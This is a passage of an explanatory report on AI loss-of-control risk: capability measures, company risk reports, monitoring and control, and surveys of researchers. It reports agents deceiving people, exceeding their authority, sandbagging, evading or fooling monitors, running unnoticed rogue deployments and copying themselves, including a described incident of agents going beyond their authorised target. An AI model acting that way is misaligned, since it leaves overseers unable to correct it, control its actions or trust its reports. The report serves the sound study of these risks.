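The first three questions match the conditions for active loss of control that Bengio and colleagues set out. They list seven relevant capabilities, including deceiving people, evading oversight and copying itself, and expect that a system would need to combine several. They assess opportunity by considering how important the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can reach, and what it has permission to do. For example, an agent with a cloud computing account could start new servers, while a customer service chatbot could not.

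In July 2026, Casper and Mindermann gave the fourth question more weight by making societal resilience, or preparing society to withstand failures, its own research area. They did so because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

The risk is low if assessors can confidently answer "no" to any of the first three questions or "yes" to the fourth. An agent able to disable a bank's monitoring software poses little danger if it never tries, cannot reach the software, or would be switched off within a minute. For years, assessors could rely mainly on the first question, because AI systems were not capable enough. As models improve, assessors depend more on the other three, which are harder to answer.

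### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of agents' capability is the time horizon, which METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time the task takes a person:

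P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ).

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, and b sets how quickly the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is h, because the formula gives one half when t equals h. If h is 4 hours and b is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 16-hour task, so its 80% time horizon is one hour.

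The curve doesn't show how widely success rates vary among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

The latest estimate, from June 2026, is for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face attack. Its 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, according to eWeek's July 2026 article on the test. METR does not trust its measurements above 16 hours, including the higher figure here, probably in part because its test set has few long tasks. After METR expanded the set in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

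An agent's time horizon measures how difficult a task it can complete, not how dangerous it is or how long it can run unsupervised, and agents usually finish tasks much faster than people do. METR's tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas an agent trying to escape control would face people who react to what it does. The horizon also does not measure propensity or opportunity, so an agent with a 100-hour horizon and no network connection may be safer than one with a two-hour horizon and full access to a hospital's records.

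A short horizon does not prove that an agent is safe either. METR tests one agent at a time and leaves out work that can easily be split into independent pieces. The OpenAI agents in July shared discoveries and passed on unfinished projects, so together they could do things that their individual horizons would not have predicted.

### Inside Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report: August 2026* applies the four questions in unusual detail. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic…*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, works through the report's argument about misalignment.

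Anthropic describes eight ways a model with powerful access inside an organisation could cause catastrophic harm. A model could weaken safety research by holding back effort or actively sabotaging it. It could help future misaligned models by planting flaws in code or corrupting their training data. It could copy itself to outside computers, or keep running inside Anthropic without anyone's knowledge. It could also undermine other AI companies or the decisions of major governments.

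For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic multiplies how likely it is, how much harm it would cause, and how likely safeguards are to fail. The ratings are in words rather than numbers.

| Kind of misalignment | How likely and how harmful | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Already observed, but with low expected harm | Low |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very unlikely; harm not rated | Somewhat low |
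| Unknown, severe and limited to certain situations | Low | Low |

On capability, Anthropic argues that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models are not capable enough to do so. On propensity, it argues that it trained these models in much the same way as earlier ones, which had shown no severe misalignment in most situations. When its researchers deliberately trained a model to be misaligned, the bad behaviour was easy to see. Anthropic became less confident in this last argument after the Hugging Face attack.

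The argument about recovery is that a misaligned model would probably make several harmful attempts, that some would happen where Anthropic is monitoring, that the monitors would catch at least one, and that staff would then stop the rest. If monitors had a 30% chance of catching each attempt independently, they would catch at least one of ten attempts 97% of the time. But a model that tried only once would escape detection 70% of the time, and one that had found a blind spot in the monitors might escape detection every time.

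Much of the case depends on Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight. If the claim is right, the absence of detected misalignment is good evidence that there is little to detect. Several of the low ratings depend on this claim and would all be wrong if it were false.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the estimated risk depends on whether models can hide what they are doing. Suppose there is a 2% chance that hidden misalignment exists, a 10% chance that it would lead to a catastrophic attempt, and a 20% chance that safeguards would fail. Multiplying these gives an overall risk of 0.04%. If models can hide what they are doing, the figures might be 20%, 50% and 80%, which gives 8%. Even a 5% chance that Anthropic is wrong about covert capabilities would raise the overall risk to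 about 0.44%, or 11 times the first estimate.

The LessWrong explainer accepts the case against severe misalignment across most situations, but finds the argument for considering only eight routes unsatisfying because it amounts to saying that Anthropic tried hard and could not think of others. Anthropic acknowledges that deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, is hard to detect. It also acknowledges that, when it published the report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the UK AI Security Institute's test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online.

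### METR's view from outside

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, assessed how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using AI internally. According to METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025), its assessment of GPT-5 inspired it to extend such work across the industry. METR considers regular assessments of whole companies more promising than assessments of single models at release, because a misaligned model could do damage before release, while the company was using it internally.

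In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR assessed agents' capabilities using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies. Agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting an opponent's behaviour, skills an agent would need to evade control for long.

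On propensity, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the task or appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment, which would include Anthropic's blackmail experiment, and relied more on incidents and on cheating in its own tests.

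A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misaligned model to test whether people would notice. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately. Because the most capable models still write out their reasoning on hard tasks, METR concluded that it would be very hard for them to evade monitoring as the researcher did. This protection would weaken if future models no longer needed to reason in readable text.

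METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

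The Hugging Face incident two months later was not quite a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had launched the agents itself. It still fits METR's conclusions fairly well, because the agents went unnoticed for days but could not withstand OpenAI's efforts to stop them.

### How official judgements moved

In 2025, the first *International AI Safety Report* and the first Singapore Consensus judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control. Bengio and colleagues reached the same conclusion in February 2026, but added that systems were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. They found that agents lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers.

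That assessment used evidence published before December 2025, and parts of it soon became outdated. By the summer, for example, an agent in one of Anthropic's tests had worked alone for more than a day. The main conclusion still held after the July incident, because OpenAI regained control.

Anthropic's ratings also changed during 2026. Its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 rated the risk of catastrophe "very low but not negligible". METR (2026) reviewed the report in March and agreed with the rating, but found several supporting claims weak. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models. Three days later, Anthropic corrected the document to clarify that testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system rather than the whole system.

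Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating to "low" in August. Anthropic attributed the increase to greater uncertainty after the disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests, and kept the rating for the later Claude Fable 5.1. The ratings are not probabilities, so outsiders cannot tell how large the increase was.

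METR's March review shows why such disclosures matter. METR said it was more confident partly because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. At the time, Anthropic had not yet discovered the January intrusion by an early version of that model. The intrusion happened in a test rather than in public use, so METR's statement was still correct, but the model's record was worse than it seemed.

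The 2026 Singapore Consensus, published in July, puts more emphasis on existing problems. Casper and Mindermann describe AI behaviour that undermines control as "now a major challenge to safety testing in practice" and as an early warning of loss of control. They also warn that companies increasingly use AI to oversee AI, which could leave people unable to verify the oversight. In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that stopping the July attack gave no assurance that people could reliably control agents today.

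None of these assessments concludes that current systems could permanently escape control. In early 2025, assessors could offer reassurance by pointing to what AI systems were unable to do, but by late 2026 they relied much more on companies' ability to notice and stop bad behaviour.

### What single-agent tests miss

A companion report to the Singapore Consensus sets out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. It lists one of them, "multi-agent stability", under testing and deployment. It finds that practices for multi-agent systems are less mature than those for some other principles and are still being researched. The Singapore Consensus itself calls for adversarial tests of several agents working together and for monitoring of groups of agents after deployment. Assessors therefore have no established measure for groups comparable to METR's time horizon for single agents.

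Casper and Mindermann also note that responsibility is spread across model developers, the businesses that use agents, cloud providers and open-source projects. They conclude that none of them alone can ensure that agents are reliable and secure.

Good behaviour in a test of separate agents is weak evidence that a large group will behave well. Suppose one agent in 20,000 would set up an unauthorised message board when it got stuck. A test of 1,000 agents working separately would miss this behaviour about 95% of the time. If a company then launched 60,000 agents that shared a service, there would also be about a 95% chance that at least one would set up a board. Other agents could then find the board and join in, even if none of them would have started one. Single-agent tests, however many were run, would not show how agents respond to a board because the agents tested would have no board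 to find.

Test results also depend on the tools and limits that researchers choose. Before a full evaluation, METR tries different scaffolding on a small set of tasks, because poor scaffolding can make a capable model look weak. Agents have a limited budget of time and tokens, and reviewers check whether it was large enough. A single test can rarely measure both capability and propensity well, because a capability test should provide generous tools to find out what a model could do at its best, while a propensity test should use the tools, instructions and safeguards that the agent will have in practice.

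After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a propensity test to check whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra in none, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. This is a large improvement on a problem OpenAI already knew about, but it may not carry over to other problems, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5 after the blackmail test. The result also does not show what Astra would do if hundreds of other agents had already gone beyond their authorised target and were asking for help.

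### Where measurement runs out

Some quantities in a risk assessment cannot yet be measured. Researchers cannot count how often AI systems cause permanent loss of control, because it has never happened. They also cannot test a model that does not exist yet, or run an experiment on how governments would respond to a crisis. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the evidence is insufficient to determine whether today's capabilities and propensities would grow into a risk of loss of control. They also find that detailed threat models are lacking, and that there is no easy way to decide how dangerous a model must be before safeguards should be mandatory.

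Assessors use judgement to fill these gaps. Anthropic's staff decided which eight routes to consider, and METR decided how much weight to give staged demonstrations. For future capabilities, Bengio and colleagues drew on forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute and on four OECD scenarios for 2030, which range from stagnation to faster progress.

Experts disagree most about questions that measurement cannot answer. Some experts cited by Bengio and colleagues consider human extinction plausible. Others expect that AI systems will never become capable enough to pose such a threat, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. An assessor can include such a judgement in a rating like "low", but outsiders then cannot examine it. Alternatively, the assessor can ask many experts the same precise question and publish how much their answers differ.

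## What surveys of AI researchers say

In one large survey, about half of the AI researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. In another, only about 3% named existential risk as what worried them most about AI. These results are compatible because the surveys asked different questions. A researcher could easily give a 10% chance of such an outcome and still worry more about something else. Citing only one of the surveys could therefore mislead readers about whether experts fear a catastrophe.

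### What AI Impacts asked

The higher figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. The paper appeared in a journal in October 2025, but the research group AI Impacts ran the survey in October 2023. The group invited researchers who had published in 2022 at one of five major AI conferences or in a leading journal. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded.

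Each participant answered only some of the questions, which kept the survey short and let Grace and colleagues test how much the wording mattered. Almost everyone considered the long-run effects of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100% probability among five outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". Most also received a direct question, randomly chosen from three, about extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

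| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| AI that outperforms people at every task has extremely bad effects, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

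The means for the three direct questions come from Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), an earlier preprint with the same title.

The question about control is the most relevant here, but the answers to it are hard to interpret. Extinction from an inability to control AI is one form of extinction from AI advances, so it cannot be the more likely of the two. Yet the people who were asked the narrower question gave higher probabilities. The gap between 47% and 51% could be chance, since different people answered the two questions, but the median was also twice as high for the narrower question. One possible explanation is that naming a specific cause makes an outcome easier to imagine. The higher figures are therefore poor evidence that researchers consider control the main danger.

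### The typical answer and the average answer

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high probabilities. If ten researchers answered 1%, 1%, 1%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 40% and 80%, the median would be 5% and the mean 15.8%, both close to the real results for "future AI advances". The two highest answers make up 76% of the total.

The median is a better guide to what a typical researcher believes. The mean takes the high estimates into account, so it is more useful to someone who thinks any of the ten could be right and can't tell which. But its usefulness depends heavily on whether the person who answered 80% had a good reason.

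Reports of such surveys often give the share of researchers above a threshold instead, and a small change in the threshold can change that share a lot because people tend to answer in round numbers. In the example, 40% of the researchers gave at least 10%, but only 20% gave more than 10%. Grace and colleagues use both "at least" and "more than" for their own results. "At least" must be correct for the question about control, because if 51% had answered above 10%, the median would also have been above 10%.

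Between 2022 and 2023, respondents came to expect powerful AI sooner without becoming more pessimistic about its effects. In the 2022 survey, researchers gave even odds of AI outperforming people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, they gave even odds by 2047. The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of extremely bad effects fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean estimate fell from 14% to 9%. The median estimate was 5% in both years, as it was in 2016.

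Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that she had run another round in 2024 and that the results were coming soon. AI Impacts does not appear to have published them yet.

### What worries researchers most

The 3% figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The team, at University College London, emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint website between 2020 and early 2024. The survey ran in June and July 2024, and the final dataset includes 4,260 people. The team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. They then sorted 3,718 answers into up to three categories each.

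| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Too little human oversight of AI decisions | 1.9% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

The 3.4% leaves out some people who worried about loss of control. The last four categories in the table all concern it in some form, and their shares add up to 10.3%. Some answers may count in more than one of these categories, so the true share is between 4.0% and 10.3%. Loss of control was a minority concern even at the upper figure, which is about as large as the share for malicious use.

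O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", the view that Narayanan and Kapoor defend. In their survey, 9% of respondents thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, while 87% thought the benefits were greater or that the two were balanced.

### Why both results can be true

A researcher can take a risk seriously without it being their main worry. For example, they could put the chance of extinction over the next century at 10% but name misinformation as their main worry because it is already happening. If every researcher thought this way, all of them would meet the 10% threshold in the AI Impacts survey and none would name existential risk in the London survey.

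AI Impacts' own data support this explanation. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 participants how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. False information came first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Ranked by extreme concern, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals came seventh, and AI systems with the wrong goals gaining power and reducing people's role in decisions came tenth. Much like the London respondents, AI Impacts' respondents put loss of control well below misinformation when the question invited comparison with other problems.

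There is therefore no single answer to how many researchers take the risk seriously. In the next table, the 3% and 9% figures come from O'Donovan and colleagues, and the rest come from Grace and colleagues.

| What researchers said | Share |
|---|---|
| Existential risk is their main worry about AI | 3% |
| AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 9% |
| There is at least a 10% chance that AI will have extremely bad effects | 38% |
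| AI doing what people ask for instead of what they want is a very important problem, or among the field's most important | 54% |
| People's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research | 55% |
| There is at least a 5% chance that AI will have extremely bad effects | 58% |
| Society should give AI safety research more priority | 70% |

A majority wanted more safety research, even though 55% thought that misunderstandings explained much of people's concern. Both views make sense if researchers were thinking of different fears. For example, someone might dismiss stories about robots that hate people but still want to know whether an agent will follow its instructions. Grace and colleagues did not specify whose concerns they meant, so the 55% figure does not show that most researchers reject the serious arguments about loss of control.

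Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a summary by the London team, says the answers were valuable for showing how researchers perceive current risks, not as predictions. This limit is sensible, and it means the 3% can't be used to refute a probability estimate. AI Impacts' percentages, in turn, don't show that researchers would put extinction ahead of more immediate problems.

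### Why researchers disagree

Some well-known researchers disagree far more than these averages suggest. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looks for the beliefs behind such differences. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a large machine learning conference, and about 10% responded. His sample of 111 also included some graduate students and a few AI safety researchers.

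Field found two clusters of beliefs. Respondents who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn off a system that behaved badly, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation. Of all respondents, 35% agreed that people could always turn AI systems off, 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge, and 77% thought that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

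The Hugging Face attack shows why Field's question about the off-switch is hard to answer. OpenAI was able to stop its agents, which fits the tool view, but it took 11 days to notice them. Researchers who agree on both facts could still answer differently.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Of his respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves), 15% agreed that people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

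The evidence for this explanation is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in opinions. People could also read about safety because they are already concerned. Field's experiment partly tested whether reading changes opinions. He gave each participant one of four short readings, three warnings about advanced technology and one ordinary news article about AI, and found no statistically significant difference in how their opinions changed. But only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per reading, and each reading took only a few minutes. A larger trial with a longer course of reading might find an effect.

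### Interviews about automated AI research

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. The interviewers asked about AI systems that could do AI research and so help to build more capable successors. Twenty of the 25 researchers identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

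Many participants expected AI to become more autonomous gradually. AI would first speed up people's programming, then handle parts of a research project while people set the direction, and eventually run whole projects itself. One professor expected people to become the bottleneck at that point and said "the companies will try to remove the humans". The same competitive pressure could lead companies to stop requiring human approval for ordinary agents' actions.

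The participants gave two main reasons for concern. In 18 interviews, they said that automated research would make other AI risks worse by speeding up progress in general. In 17, they feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or regulate it. Concentration of power came up in only six. These reasons mostly concern how much time people would have to notice and correct problems, and they do not require an AI system that seeks power.

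The 20 out of 25 shouldn't be taken as 80% of AI researchers, because Field and colleagues looked for people who had already worked on or thought about this topic. They invited 182 people, whom they found by searching for papers on terms such as "recursive self-improvement", through specialist workshops, and through personal contacts and recommendations. People who study a risk are more likely to consider it urgent, although the researchers also sought out critics. They used Claude to help sort participants' views into categories, including how serious they thought the risk was. One researcher developed the other categories alone, so nobody could check how far two people would have agreed.

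The interviews are better evidence of where experts differ. In 16 of them, participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth, such as limited computing power or data. Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers may have seen evidence that others have not, but some joined those companies because they already believed in the technology. Some participants also pointed out that companies have a financial incentive to exaggerate what AI can do.

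### Who did not answer

Most of the researchers invited to each of these surveys did not take part. The response rate was 15% for AI Impacts, about 10% for Field and 7.6% for the London team. The London figure counts everyone who started the survey, but the team analysed answers from only 4.3% of the people it emailed.

If a fraction r of invited researchers responds and a share p of them gives some answer, the share among all invited researchers is

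rp + (1 − r)q,

where q is the unknown share among those who did not respond. For the AI Impacts question about "future AI advances", r is 0.15 and p is 0.47. If no non-respondent would have given at least 10%, the overall share is 7%. If all of them would have, it is 92%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the formula shows how much depends on people who said nothing. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to give at least 10%, the overall share would be about 27%.

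Grace and colleagues tried to limit this problem by describing the topic only vaguely in the invitations and offering $50 for taking part, so that people without strong views would also have a reason to respond. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, which is evidence that committed campaigners did not dominate the sample. Most demographic groups also responded at similar rates. But two researchers of the same age and country can have very different opinions about AI, so similar rates do not rule out bias.

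Some sceptics dropped out because of the questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a major association of AI researchers, declined to take part after reading them. AI Impacts' records show that 3,270 people opened the survey and 492 of them answered nothing. Even if all 492 would have given less than 10%, the 47% would fall only to about 40%. This calculation cannot account for people who ignored the invitation or had heard about the survey beforehand.

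### Leading questions and vague outcomes

Dietterich also objected that asking for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI poses an existential threat. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that AI Impacts treated researchers as having special knowledge of the future, and that its questions did not allow for other ways of thinking about risk.

Grace and colleagues reply that they used several wordings and got broadly similar results. But all their wordings mentioned extinction, so comparing them cannot show how mentioning it affected the answers. They also describe a study by Karger and colleagues in which wording had a much larger effect. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were lower by a factor of nearly a million when the question gave examples of the odds of other rare events. If AI researchers reacted as strongly, an answer of 5% could become one in 20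 million. Grace and colleagues think that researchers' technical training may make them less susceptible, but they did not test this with example odds.

Wording also had a large effect on respondents' own forecasts. They gave even odds that AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116, although an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. The questions differed in other ways too, but the 69-year gap is a good reason not to treat either answer as precise.

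A survey with a different design somewhat supports the claim that concern is widespread. In 2022, Michael and colleagues asked researchers who work on language whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed. The question did not mention extinction or ask for a probability. But it did name a catastrophe, and "plausibly" could mean a 1% chance to one person and 30% to another.

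The outcomes in AI Impacts' questions are also vague. "Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" covers both a sudden takeover and a gradual loss of influence in which people remain rich. Two of the three direct questions have no deadline, so one researcher might be thinking of 2040 and another of the year 3000. Grace and colleagues note that the answers were close to those for "extremely bad" effects, which might mean that respondents had similar outcomes in mind. It could also mean that respondents choose 5% for almost any remote and frightening possibility. Researchers could test these explanations by asking about extinction and disempowerment separately, each with a deadline.

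### Funding and viewpoint

Critics also point to who runs and pays for the surveys. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, paid for the AI Impacts survey. A fellowship programme in AI safety supported Field. The London team also has a viewpoint, arguing that debate about AI gives too much attention to speculative risks.

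Funders and researchers can influence a survey most easily through the choice of questions. A group concerned about extinction asks how likely it is, while a group concerned about how people use AI asks what worries researchers now. Each can get the headline it expects without altering any answers. Grace and colleagues registered their analysis plan before the 2023 survey and published the anonymised data and the full list of questions. This makes it unlikely that the results were manipulated and lets critics reanalyse the data, but it does not make the choice of questions neutral.

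### Whether AI researchers can forecast

People who know how to build AI are not necessarily good at predicting its effects on society. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that experts often forecast poorly in their own fields, and that the survey respondents' answers differed so much that few could be close to the truth.

Some of the survey's other predictions can already be checked. In 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one with a Millennium Prize, within 27 years. OpenAI's agents solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes, in under three. This is a large miss on a technical question, where AI researchers should have the greatest advantage, though one miss does not discredit the whole survey, particularly since the forecast gave some chance of earlier success. The miss does not show whether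 the researchers' estimates of extinction risk are too low or too high, because those also depend on how well safety research, companies and governments respond.

Averaging many answers can cancel out individual mistakes, but only if the mistakes are fairly independent. AI researchers read the same papers and attend the same conferences, so they may share errors, as AI models do. Under the formula Kohli used for panels of AI judges, an average correlation of just 0.1 between researchers' errors would make the 1,321 answers about "future AI advances" equivalent to about 10 independent ones. The 0.1 is only an illustration, since nobody can measure errors about an event that has not happened.

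A large survey gives a precise estimate of what respondents believe, but a much less precise estimate of what will happen. The responses are still useful because they show that concern about catastrophe extends beyond a few activists, and that most researchers do not consider catastrophe the most likely outcome. Forecasting panels try to make more accurate predictions, partly by including people whose past forecasts were accurate.

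### What the surveys do not ask about agents

None of these surveys measures how researchers think autonomy or communication between agents affects the risk, though some include questions on related topics. Grace and colleagues asked roughly 650 people which of 11 traits at least some leading AI systems would have in 2043. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait that the median respondent considered less likely than not. This result is relevant to the argument from instrumental convergence, but not to whether an agent becomes more dangerous when it runs for a week without approval.

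Field's question about turning AI off concerns oversight, but he did not vary how much freedom the AI had. The 2025 interviews covered highly autonomous systems only in AI research, and did not separate their autonomy from their ability to build better AI. In the London survey, about 70 people raised too little human oversight as a concern without being prompted. None of the survey's published categories covers communication between agents.

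Citing AI Impacts' 51% as evidence that companies should restrict autonomy therefore adds a premise that the respondents did not necessarily accept. A researcher could give a 10% chance of extinction while thinking of one extremely capable system that never communicates with another AI. The lack of answers about communication also does not mean that researchers consider it safe. Most of these surveys took place when agents could do much less than they can now, and all of them came before the Hugging Face attack.

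A new survey could fill this gap by dividing researchers into random groups and asking each group for the probability that, before 2030, AI agents will cause an incident that does at least $1.4 billion of damage and takes people more than a month to contain. The groups' questions would differ only in whether agents need human approval for irreversible actions and whether they can exchange messages with other companies' agents.

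## What forecasting panels, structured expert studies and open letters add

Most surveys of AI researchers record answers that people gave alone and in one sitting. Other studies try to get better-considered judgements. Some let experts read one another's reasons and revise their answers, while others recruit people with unusually good forecasting records. People who sign open letters publicly endorse a shared statement but give no estimates. The estimates in these studies range from well below 1% to 70%, largely because the questions describe very different events.

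### How a Delphi study works

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions in several rounds without meeting. After each round, the organisers show them the group's anonymised answers and reasons. Experts who misread a definition can then correct their answers, and anonymity makes it harder for a well-known expert to sway the others.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare 24 risks. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025, which 214 people completed. Participants rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

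For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it could cause in the five years to late 2030. Experts did this once for "business as usual", with no additional safeguards against AI risks, and once for a world in which companies and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

The researchers then calculated a severity score for each risk. As MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains, this is a weighted average of the five levels:

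severity = 1p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅,

where p₁ is the probability of negligible harm and p₅ the probability of catastrophe. A risk that is certain to cause level 3 harm scores 3, and so does one with a 50% chance of negligible harm and a 50% chance of catastrophe. For loss of control, the probability of catastrophe is therefore more informative than the score.

### What the experts said about loss of control

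Two of the 24 risks are especially relevant to loss of control. One is AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals, which is close to misalignment. The other is AI having dangerous capabilities, such as deception, cyberattack skills and the ability to copy itself. The table compares them with three other risks that experts rated highly. The last column shows how many experts chose each risk when asked which three worried them most.

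| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic safeguards | Experts who put it in their top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% | Outside the five most chosen |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | Outside the five most chosen |

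The estimates for the two risks can't be added together, because a misaligned system that used a dangerous capability would fit both descriptions, and a person who misused such a capability might too. The 21.5% is therefore not an estimate of loss of control.

The last column also measures something different from the others, because every expert could choose from all 24 risks, while only those who claimed relevant expertise estimated the probabilities. Disinformation and the loss of a shared sense of reality were among the five most common choices, as in other surveys where researchers compared loss of control with more familiar problems.

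The study also lists multi-agent risks separately, which is unusual, and defines them to include conflict, collusion and cascading failures. They were not among the five most severe risks, but like all 24 risks in the study, they still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe with pragmatic safeguards. The 109 experts who said they knew about multi-agent risks differed on why they matter. One called them a catalyst for other risks more than a risk of their own. Another was less worried about a sudden leap by one very capable system than about many agents dividing up work faster than people could oversee it. A third feared a passive loss of control, in which society would come to depend on millions of interacting agents and be unable to switch them off to find a fault.

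Experts disagreed about whether AI can have goals. Some argued that current systems only reflect human values in their training. One participant replied that a coding agent that deletes a database table as part of a larger job counts as pursuing its own goal, regardless of how it works internally. People on both sides could agree on how often such deletions occur and still give different probabilities for "AI pursuing its own goals". Saeri and colleagues found that severity estimates differed most over the chance of catastrophe, so the averages do not represent a consensus.

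### A low bar for catastrophe

In this study, "catastrophic" outcomes included $100 billion in losses, more than a million deaths, global democratic collapse and a worldwide loss of privacy. MIT FutureTech told experts to use the highest severity level that any type of harm reached, so an expert who expected enormous financial losses but no deaths could give a high probability of catastrophe.

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described the leading result as a 20% chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do harm on a scale "that could kill millions". The study did not collect estimates for millions of deaths separately from the other harms, so its results cannot support that description.

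The results also don't show that some catastrophe is almost certain. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). But the risks overlap and have common causes, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability.

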